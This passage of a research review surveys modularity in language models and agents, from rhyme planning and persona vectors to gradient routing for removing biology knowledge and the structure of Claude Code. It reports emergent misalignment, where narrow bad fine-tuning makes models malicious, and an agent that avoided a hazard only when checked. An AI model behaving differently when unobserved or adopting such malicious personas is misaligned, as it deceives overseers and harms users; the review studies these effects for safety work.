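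Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call it universal. In 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, they found that changing the hidden state at a single token altered both the rhyme and the words before it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used activation patching to find which token matters in models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. But replacing that state redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the time and mostly through five attention heads. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

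The two studies are compatible, because most of the effect that Maar and colleagues found probably comes from the last word of the first line. If a researcher makes the representation of "fright" resemble that of "pain", the next line will rhyme with "pain" even if the model does not plan the rhyme before reaching the end of that line. Their better evidence is that when the first line and the final word of the second were deleted, models restored a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Planning a few words ahead could explain this, since Hanna and Ameisen occasionally found features for a word such as "night" that activate just in time for the model to write "in the night".

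These results aren't evidence of a single planner. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for "an accountant" and for couplets, and describe planning as piecemeal. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) found planning sites for rhyme but not for code or cooking. Its method needs a distinct set of features for each kind of planned item, so it may miss planning in those areas. These experiments also cover at most a line of text and include no feedback. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage more planning, because a model then has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

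### Directions that change a model's character

A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is much narrower than a goal such as helping a user or gaining power. Most of the evidence on broader goals comes from studies of a model's character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. For example, the model might name Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

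Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's learned features before and after such training. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model's hidden state produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Training on secure code for 35 small steps also suppressed the misbehaviour, cutting misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent.

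The toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, as would happen if its goals changed and its knowledge stayed intact. But a feature for sarcasm did produce more factual errors, so this separation doesn't hold for every trait.

The effect also appears in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four of them on subtly harmful advice, after which 17 to 35 per cent of their answers were misaligned. Adding a single feature's direction to the hidden state, called steering, raised the rate to 62 per cent in a version of Gemma 3 27B without harmful training. Steering could also cut a misaligned model's rate to about 1 per cent. Random features had almost no effect, but only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising caused misalignment.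 In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the features best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it, which would be odd if the model kept its goals in one place.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, don't require an autoencoder. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it, and average the hidden states over its answers:

*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

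Adding a multiple of *v* to the hidden state strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also use the same vectors to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's character.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, captured 70 per cent of the variation among roles. The main one separated roles like the usual helpful assistant from fantastical ones. The researchers then stopped models from drifting too far from the assistant end:

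*h* ← *h* + max(τ − *h*·*v*, 0) · *v*

Here *v* has length 1 and points towards the assistant, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the hidden state is at 2, the rule adds 3 units of *v*. If the state is already at 6, nothing changes. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these tests to choose the best of many settings, so performance may drop somewhat on other tasks.

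### A module or a setting?

A direction in the residual stream holds a value that some components write and others read. It does no processing itself, so it is more like a setting than a module. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend a similar view in *Where is the Mind?*. They argue that a few thousand examples of bad code can't teach a model how to give malicious medical advice or praise dictators, so the circuits for this must already exist. On their account, persona vectors are "gateway features" that determine which of these circuits are active. They point out that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. We would expect this if later components have to read the setting before acting on it.

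The strength of the setting varies by domain, model and input. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that the effects of persona steering differ across domains, and that its effects on two reasoning benchmarks nearly vanished in a model with 14 billion parameters. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), some inputs respond strongly to a steering vector, while others respond in the opposite direction or not at all. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) concludes that persona vectors are more useful for showing what training has encouraged than for adjusting a model's traits.

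The components that write the value are a better candidate for a module. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) traced six personas in Qwen2.5-7B mainly to the same three attention heads in layer 20, and found a similar trio in Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted Qwen to adopt a persona, then set these three heads to zero, followed by the main persona heads in two other layers. The persona largely disappeared, but the text stayed coherent and scores on MMLU exam questions held steady. Zeroing random heads didn't have this effect.

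The heads meet the reuse criterion because the model uses them for every persona tested. The evidence that they are separable is weaker. MMLU scores are a poor check, because in the same study they barely changed even when steering made the model's writing incoherent. The persona also came from the prompt, so the heads may only pass the prompt's instruction on to the answer. A persona trained into the weights by fine-tuning would be a harder test. In two larger models, several layers had such heads.

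### Retargeting the search

If a model stored its goal in a separate place, developers might make it safe by editing that place. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed this in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "just retarget the search". Developers would find the model's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then find the process that searches for ways to achieve goals and connect it to that concept.

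The proposal assumes that the model has a usable concept of the target and a general search process that accepts any goal. Wentworth admits that either could fail. He also says developers would still have to choose the right target, and would probably have to repeat the edit during training, before a misaligned model could emerge.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that search is inefficient. A model that compares ten plans and picks the best has done most of the work in coming up with those ten, and its habits for doing so may suit only its old goal. He gave the example of A*, a standard method for finding routes, which explores first the option *n* with the lowest value of:

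*f*(*n*) = cost so far + estimated remaining cost

Changing the destination isn't enough if the estimate was learned for the old one. Wentworth replied that such estimates can be general. In a maze, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is a useful estimate for any destination. He also argued that people must have a search process that accepts new goals, because they constantly take on new tasks at work. Shah accepted that a model could work this way, with one outermost search calling others on smaller problems, but still expected most systems to be more specialised.

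Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as an example. Someone could in principle set its search to keep as many pawns as possible, but its methods for judging positions were built for winning and would be of little use for that goal. I find this the most convincing objection because, if it is right, a retargeted model would pursue its new goal badly even if the edit worked.

*The pointer resolution problem* questions the other assumption, arguing that the model may have a concept of what people want, but one too fuzzy to serve as a target.

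Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing so far to a separate part for goals in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had models choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task based on the choices, and found a direction in the hidden state that predicts the scores. In Gemma-3-27B, they added this direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. Depending on the sign, the model chose the first task about 1 or 99 per cent of the time. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

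Different personas partly share this direction. When the researchers prompted the model to be evil, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), but the direction learned from the assistant still predicted them weakly (0.24). Across six personas, steering the model along it moved choices from about 5 to 95 per cent. Something in the model therefore represents what counts as good for the current persona in a similar way across personas.

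Wentworth's proposal requires giving the model a lasting goal from which it works out its own options, but this intervention only marks one of two options as attractive. Together with the piecemeal planning in Qwen3, this result suggests that these open models have parts of what retargeting needs but no general search with a single slot for its goal. Larger models trained with more reinforcement learning could differ.

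### A world model with a separate actor

Designers can also build the separation in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module gives each predicted state a score, with lower scores for better outcomes. The actor then adjusts its proposal to reduce the total score. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. LeCun left open how the configurator could learn to break a task into subgoals.

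Meta built part of this design in V-JEPA 2, which it released in June 2025. The system learned from more than a million hours of video, and a version for robots learned the effects of actions from about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Its goal is a picture of the desired result. At each step it chooses:

actions = the sequence that minimises ‖predicted state − goal state‖

The system carries out the first action, observes the scene again and repeats the calculation. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. Replacing the goal picture changes the goal without changing the world model, so the system passes the swap test by design. But people had to supply pictures of intermediate steps for these tasks, which the configurator was supposed to do.

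### Slow planners and fast controllers

Some robots split control between networks that run at different speeds. In Helix, which the company Figure presented in February 2025, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a list of numbers to a controller with 80 million parameters, which moves the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Helix 02, from January 2026, adds a third network that handles balance and coordination 1,000 times a second. Figure showed it unloading and reloading a dishwasher, but we can't tell from a demonstration how often a robot fails.

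In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, a planner sends instructions to a controller in ordinary language. The planner breaks a request, such as sorting rubbish by local rules, into steps, looks up the rules online, and sends the controller one instruction at a time. It checks that each step has succeeded before sending the next instruction.

The interface between the planner and the controller affects how easily developers can change one without the other. Figure trained both networks of the original Helix together, so the numbers that pass between them form a code specific to that pair, and a new planner would need further training to use it. With Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind could replace the specialised planner with a general Gemini model and keep the controller. The general model did worse on long tasks, which shows that the planner matters.

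Both designs put some of the agency in the controller, which also has a target, chooses movements towards it and corrects them when an object slips. Without the planner, the system could still pursue short goals.

### Putting a predictor in a loop

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to leave the actor out altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories and estimates how likely each is, given the data. It passes them to a second part, which answers questions by weighing the theories:

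*P*(answer) = Σ *P*(answer | theory) × *P*(theory | data)

The system could help with research, or act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high. The paper presents a research plan and some supporting theory, not a working system on the scale of current language models.

Such a predictor has no goal of its own if the design works, but a short program can supply one. The program lists possible actions, asks how likely each is to achieve the goal, carries out the best and reports what happened:

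next action = the *a* that maximises *P*(goal | history, action *a*)

The loop represents a goal, chooses actions and revises them after feedback, so the whole system is an agent. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 shows that this works in practice without a trained actor. Instead, a generic procedure samples action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results and samples again near them. Software that runs a language model as an agent makes a similar change to a system that began as a text predictor.

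One defence of Bengio's approach is that such loops are slow, since ten options at each of six steps already give a million sequences to check. But a predictor with a lot of information about people can also predict what an expert would do next, which narrows the options to a few good ones. Shah's point about search applies here too, since a system that can propose good plans already has most of what it needs to act.

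Removing the actor therefore leaves a predictor that is not an agent, though others can still build agents with it. This separation is useful because people can read the program that contains the goal and can stop the loop without changing the predictor. These advantages depend on the predictor having no hidden aims, which is harder to guarantee if it learns by imitating text from people who have aims.

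A predictor can also become part of a feedback loop that nobody designed. Suppose a system forecasts bank failures, customers act on its forecasts, and developers retrain it on the results. Predicting that a weak bank will fail can make it fail, so training rewards forecasts that make themselves come true. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this by training the predictor without rewarding it for influencing events. To judge whether a system is really non-agentic, an evaluator therefore has to trace its outputs outside the model and check whether their consequences return as input or training data.

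## Training a model so that its parts stay separate

Training doesn't reliably divide a model into clean modules, so a developer who wants removable or replaceable parts has to build the division into training. One way is to train different parts on different data, such as some experts on medical text and others on code. Developers can also use every weight to process an example but restrict which weights the example can change. Other methods limit the connections between neurons, or train the parts separately and join them later. All of these methods restrict what the model can learn or how it learns, so they usually reduce performance or require more memory or compute.

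### Choosing experts by document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changes how a mixture-of-experts model assigns tokens to experts. A standard router chooses experts separately for each token and often ends up sorting tokens by type of word. In EMO, all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. Most documents stay on one subject, so this groups text by subject without labels.

For a document of *T* tokens, EMO averages each expert's routing weight *p*ₑ(*t*) and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages:

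pool = the *d* experts with the largest (1/*T*) Σₜ *p*ₑ(*t*)

The router then selects each token's experts from this pool. A standard router can send every "the" to the same expert, but EMO's can't if a football report and a mathematical proof have different pools. Pool size varies randomly between documents, because a model trained only with pools of 32 did worse with other sizes.

The pools conflict with load balancing, a penalty that stops a router from sending everything to a few experts. Developers often calculate this penalty over only a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens to spread across all the experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many more documents, so the model could use all its experts overall while each document used only some.

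They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion per token, on a trillion tokens. It has 128 experts in each layer. For each subject, they used sample questions to find the experts the router favoured, then deleted the others. The scores are percentages:

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU (exam questions) | MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | GSM8K (school word problems) |
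|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |
| Standard model, all 128 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |

With only a quarter of their experts, EMO lost about 1 point and a standard model trained on the same data lost about 10. In one word problem, Harry sleeps 9 hours, James sleeps two thirds as long, and the task is to find the difference. With eight experts per layer, EMO still answered correctly, but the standard model only repeated "2005".

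The scores are low, so small losses matter more than they seem to. Guessing gets 25 per cent on MMLU, so the full EMO model is only 17.8 points above chance. It keeps 92 per cent of that margin with 32 experts and 84 per cent with 16.

The document pools also reduce performance before anyone deletes an expert. The full model scored lower than the standard one on four of five groups of tests, and about 1 point lower on average across all five, although Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching. Removing three quarters of EMO's experts lowers its score by roughly the same amount.

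The researchers clustered tokens by how the router handled them to see what the experts specialise in. The standard model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reporting and US politics. Different subjects also used much more distinct sets of experts in EMO, especially in the later layers. EMO's experts therefore specialise by meaning, but mostly by subject or kind of text. An argument in a health article will probably go to the health experts, so EMO's groups needn't match Han and colleagues' four domains.

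The deletion test shows that a small group of experts is nearly sufficient for a subject, provided the attention heads and one expert that serves every token remain. It doesn't show that the group is necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the experts for gambling or hazardous biology, but a developer would need to delete those experts and check that the ability disappears, because the rest of the model might still have it.

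Small groups also work poorly when questions range widely. On MMLU's catch-all "other" category, groups of 8 and 32 experts from a version with less training did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues reasonably left this category out of their averages because it isn't a specific subject, but a general assistant would get many such questions.

Developers can introduce document pools late in training, but the results are weaker. A standard model that used the pools only for its last 50 billion training tokens scored 38.8 per cent on MMLU with 32 experts, compared with 41.4 per cent for EMO.

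### Four experts based on brain networks

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) decided in advance what each expert would do. They made four copies of every layer in a small pretrained model, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Each copy has its own attention heads and feed-forward block, and a router sends each token to one copy in every layer.

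Training had three stages. The researchers first trained each expert on its own phrases from 3,055 worked answers, in which GPT-4o had labelled each phrase with the expert that should handle it. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same answers. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples without labels. The specialisation survived this last stage, even though nothing forced the experts to stay separate and the dataset was about 300 times as large as the first.

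Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert raised it slightly. The results were less clear on broader benchmarks, where some groups of questions needed several experts. Removing the language expert caused large drops on most tasks. The router sends most tokens to that expert in the early layers, so it seems to be a shared first stage of processing. By contrast, removing the language neurons in the 46-task study had almost no effect on reasoning.

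The researchers also steered the model by keeping only the language expert and one other expert. In their examples, the social expert made answers more empathetic and the logic expert made them more analytical. These examples are individual conversations, so they don't measure how reliable the effect is.

The model's builders know where each function should be, so it can also be used to test the localisers borrowed from brain imaging. The localiser for demanding reasoning mostly selected units in the logic expert. The theory-of-mind localiser was less successful at finding the social expert, and the language localiser favoured the world-knowledge expert in later layers. These last two results add to the doubts about localisers.

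The effect on performance depends on the comparison. These are average scores, in per cent, over GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and BBH:

| Model | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with the same training data | 25.4 | 41.3 |
| Four copies without assigned functions | 22.2 | 37.8 |
| Four specialised copies | 25.1 | 39.4 |

Splitting the models lowered their scores, and specialisation recovered most of the loss in the smaller model and about half in the larger one. The larger specialised model scored 3.2 points below the ordinary one on MMLU, well outside the margin of error, although AlKhamissi and colleagues say that their model matches or outperforms comparable baselines. The specialised model also has to store four copies of every layer, but it runs only one for each token.

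The researchers also tried a less resource-intensive design in which the experts shared attention heads. The experts specialised when the design was used in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but not in the 3-billion-parameter one. Separate attention heads may therefore be necessary in larger models, though the researchers tested none above 3 billion parameters.

### Confining updates to removable weights

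Gradient routing doesn't need a router to choose parts while the model runs. It reserves some weights for a subject and controls which weights each training example can change:

*w* ← *w* − η · *m*(*x*) · ∂*L*(*x*)/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, η is the size of the training step, and *L*(*x*) is the loss on example *x*. The mask *m*(*x*) is 1 if the example is allowed to change that weight and 0 otherwise.

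Suppose a model's output on a biology question is the sum of two weights, *r* and *f*, which both start at 0. The right output is 1, the loss is (*r* + *f* − 1)², and the learning rate η is 0.25. The developer plans to delete *f* after training. An ordinary training step moves both weights to 0.5, so deleting *f* would leave half of the answer in *r*. If the developer instead masks updates to *r* on every example labelled as biology, only *f* changes. It moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three steps, and deleting it then removes everything the model learned about biology.

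Some biology examples will lack a label, and on those both weights can change. How much *r* learns from them depends on how much *f* has already learned:

| Training | *r* | *f* | Output after deleting *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three labelled steps | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| One labelled step, then one unlabelled | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Three labelled steps, then one unlabelled | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

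By the fourth step in the last row, *f* already produces most of the answer, so little error is left and *r* hardly changes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect absorption. It is the main advantage of gradient routing over filtering, which deletes labelled examples and lets the model learn freely from any that the labels missed. Absorption requires *f* to be active on the unlabelled examples, because otherwise *r* would have to learn the whole answer.

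Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove its ability to predict stories about trees and forests. When some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of that ability than filtering did. Another design, with a separate expert for labelled stories, failed because its other expert learned from the unlabelled ones. Gradient routing also made the model worse on other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

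Absorption can extend beyond the labelled words. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only predictions of the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state. After training, the words most closely linked to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

The largest language model in the study had 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "genome" and "influenza", to reserved neurons in eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so they were far from separable at first. Brief training on general text reversed most of the increase on general text. After the researchers also retrained the model on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on general text.

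### Removing biology from a model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking, which masks the gradients of the weights, as in the example above. Cloud and colleagues' earlier method masked the gradients of activations, which also changes the learning signal that reaches earlier layers.

On text confidently labelled as unrelated to the target subject, training switches the reserved weights off. The rest of the model learns to work without them, so deleting them does less damage. Text with uncertain labels trains the whole model normally.

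The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons, and they set these reserved parts to zero after training. They compared the result with models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

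Among models with equal loss on general subjects, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, so it had retained less knowledge of biology. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, its final loss was between those of the two filtered models. An ordinary model could reach the same general performance with only about 5 per cent less compute.

They then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training each model on a mixture of biology and other articles. The masked model and the strictly filtered model both took 350 steps to match an ordinary model's loss on biology, and the weakly filtered one took 325. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's representations of a subject, took only 50, which suggests that RMU had hidden much of the knowledge instead of removing it.

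Some of the masked model's resistance may come from its slightly worse general performance. To test this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, so that all had the same general loss. In the later stages of relearning, the masked model recovered at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. The safest conclusion is that masking is about as hard to reverse as filtering and much harder to reverse than RMU.

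The experiments measured loss on text, not whether the model could do a harmful task. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could still supply the missing information in a prompt, as with filtered models. But one training run produces two models, one with the biology knowledge for trusted users and one without it.

### Routing behaviour as well as knowledge

Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a grid, but they could check only some episodes to see which one it had reached. In those episodes, they sent updates to one expert if the agent had reached the diamond and to another if it had reached the ghost. After training, they ran the agent with only the diamond expert. When they could check 5 per cent of the squares, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as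 much checking. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when its behaviour was being checked and to seek the ghost out when it wasn't.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to pretrained language models. It freezes the original model and routes updates into adapters, small sets of added weights that developers can delete later. The monitors that flag bad behaviour in these experiments systematically miss certain kinds of cheating, which is a harder test than missing labels at random. A monitor that missed a random tenth of all cheating would still catch examples of every kind, but these monitors provide no labelled examples of the kinds they miss, so absorption has to carry over from other kinds.

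The study used models of up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised training. According to the study, these are the largest tests of gradient routing so far. Freezing the original model means such tests take fewer computing resources, but it also means that deleting an adapter removes only what the model learned during the new training, not its earlier knowledge and habits.

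### Removing connections

Béna and Goodman's toy networks specialised only when very few connections ran between their two halves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited connections throughout language models by forcing most weights to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand weights was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

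The researchers trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuits that could do simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Small circuits are easier to understand and check for overlap, but the method doesn't require different tasks to use different circuits.

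Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret.

### Training the experts apart

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose experts train separately on different datasets. Each data owner starts with the same public model, freezes it, and trains a new expert alongside it. Because every expert has learned to work with the same frozen model, developers can combine them later without joint training. The largest version has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them per token. Across 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41 per cent in relative terms.

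Training a separate expert on each owner's private text gives the strongest guarantee about data. The text changes only that owner's expert, so removing the expert removes everything the model learned from it. Removing the expert doesn't guarantee that an ability will disappear, because the public model or another expert may have learned the same thing elsewhere. If a hospital withdrew its records from such a model, the model could still answer many medical questions.

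Someone also has to decide how to divide the data before training. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed domains like these restrict what a model can learn, so they let EMO form its own groups.

### Cost and scale

| Method | Largest model tried | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Document pools (EMO) | 14 billion parameters | About 1 point across five groups of tests |
| Four brain-based experts | 3-billion-parameter base model | Four copies of every layer, and about 2 points across four benchmarks |
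| Selective gradient masking | 254 million parameters | About 5% more compute |
| Gradient routing into adapters | 32 billion parameters | Added weights, and no effect on what the model already knew |
| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times as much compute |
| Separately trained experts (FlexOlmo) | 37 billion parameters | More than half of the parameters run on every token |

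All of these models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the drawbacks of training this way could grow or shrink with scale. Shilov and colleagues found one encouraging trend with selective gradient masking. In a 64-million-parameter model, less of a subject leaked into the weights meant to stay free of it than in an 8-million-parameter model. But they kept the number of reserved neurons per layer the same at every size, and a trend among such small models is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

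### Signs that the separation has failed

Leakage is the most direct sign of failure. To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one test, they left the labels off a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it:

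leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100 per cent leakage by this definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. A developer who can't afford to train comparison models can measure how quickly the ability returns with further training. A high loss straight after deletion doesn't prove the ability is gone, as the RMU result shows.

A part may also go unused, as Vollmer's lookup memories did. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tried experts with shared attention heads, some of their smallest models often sent tokens to the language expert regardless of the subject. Developers can detect this from routing statistics with little compute, but an expert can receive many tokens and still contribute little, so they should also delete the part and measure the effect on the data it was meant to handle. If a part reserved for hazardous knowledge is unused,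 the knowledge is probably somewhere else in the model.

If deleting a part harms everything, other abilities may depend on it, or the deletion may have caused easily repaired disruption. A short period of training on unrelated text can help to distinguish the two, as with Engram's tables. In Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment, such training repaired most of the general damage, so it was probably disruption. The same test would be useful for the language expert in the brain-based model. If reasoning recovered after a few training steps without the language expert, the other experts could evidently take over its early processing, and it would be less essential than the first deletion suggested.

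## Judging whether an agent system is an integrated cognitive architecture

Developers can also create modules outside the network by building a harness that connects a model to tools, saved notes and other models. These parts are easy to list, but finding out whether they form an integrated cognitive architecture requires testing.

### The parts of Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code is a programming assistant that can read and edit files, run commands and search the web. It makes a good example because Anthropic documents it in detail and outsiders have analysed its source code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes models that reason, tools that act and the harness around them. In more detail, the parts are:

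| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the task and requests each action |
| Context window | Holds the conversation, file contents, command outputs and instructions for the current session |
| CLAUDE.md files | Hold standing instructions that the user writes |
| Auto memory | Holds notes that the model writes for later sessions |
| Skills | Hold instructions for particular jobs, which load when the model needs them |
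| Tools | Read, edit, search and run things |
| Sub-agents | Do delegated work in a separate context window and return a summary |
| Checkers | Include tests that the model runs on its own work, and a classifier model that can block risky actions |
| Permission rules and hooks | Allow, block or modify actions by fixed rules |

Anthropic calls the context window the session's "working memory". According to the developer blog codewithmukesh, it holds a million tokens by default in recent models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

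The long-term memory is just text files. At the start of each session, the harness loads the CLAUDE.md files and up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the model's own notes. Anthropic warns that the model treats all this as context, not as settings it must obey. To be sure of blocking an action, a user has to write a hook, a handler that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every command.

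Sub-agents that look like separate modules may share all their weights. Anthropic says a user-defined sub-agent runs on the same model as the main conversation unless the user chooses another. It differs from the main conversation in its instructions, its tools and the text in its context.

### One task, step by step

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into Claude Code*, followed the request "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts" through the source code of version 2.1.88. Later versions may differ in detail, but the main loop is simple:

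1. The harness assembles the model's input from its system instructions, the user's CLAUDE.md files, the state of the project and the conversation so far.
2. Five routines shorten this input if necessary. The early ones cut oversized outputs and old history, and the last has the model summarise the conversation.
3. The model replies with a request to use a tool, in this case to run the test.
4. The permission system checks the request. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it, and by default the user has to approve most actions.
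5. The harness runs the test and adds the output to the conversation.
6. The loop repeats while the model reads the error, finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the test again.
7. The loop ends when the model replies with text and no tool request.

The model chooses each of these steps after seeing the result of the last, and the harness has no planner that sets their order. Liu and colleagues cite an outside estimate that 1.6 per cent of Claude Code's source code is decision logic, with the rest devoted to permissions, storage, tools and other infrastructure. This shows how much the design leaves to the model, but it doesn't measure how much the model and the harness each contribute, because the model's own computation isn't in the source code.

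The loop also doesn't verify that the test now passes. A reply that wrongly reports success contains no tool request, so the loop ends as usual. Anthropic therefore advises users to give the model a check it can run and have it continue until the check passes.

When fixing a bug in a large project, the main model might hand the search for relevant files to Explore, a built-in sub-agent that can read code but not edit it. Explore may open dozens of files, but the main conversation receives only its summary. If the summary leaves out the line that causes the bug, the main model has to find that line itself.

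### How the parts compare with Soar's

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, by Theodore Sumers and colleagues, proposes CoALA, a framework that describes language agents in terms taken from systems like Soar. CoALA has the same four memories as Soar and two kinds of action. External actions, such as running a command, affect the world. Internal actions affect the agent's own memories. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning derives something new from the contents of working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them, and carries one out.

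Claude Code fits this framework, though some of its parts work very differently from Soar's:

| CoALA | Soar | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Current situation and goals, in symbols | Context window, in text |
| Procedural memory | Rules | Model's weights, harness code and skills |
| Semantic memory | Store of facts | CLAUDE.md files and auto memory |
| Episodic memory | Past experiences, which Soar can retrieve during a task | Saved transcripts, which the user can reopen |
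| Decision cycle | Rules propose and evaluate actions, and a fixed procedure selects one | The model requests actions, and the harness checks and runs them |
| Learning | New facts, episodes and rules, and changes in how strongly rules count | New notes and skills |

Procedural and semantic memory are less separate in Claude Code than the table suggests. CoALA classes a model's weights as procedural memory, but the experiments on Engram and on memorised text showed that weights also store many facts. Claude Code's decision cycle is also harder to inspect than Soar's, because its model usually outputs only the action it has chosen, while Soar's rules propose alternative actions that a researcher can list.

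Claude Code mostly lacks lasting learning from experience. When Soar solves a problem, it can save the solution as a rule that fires whenever the same conditions recur. It can also favor rules that have led to good results. Claude Code might instead write a note such as "start the test server before running the login tests". The note will help later only if it loads and the model follows it. The model's weights don't change, so fixing a thousand tests doesn't make it better at debugging in a project for which it has no notes.

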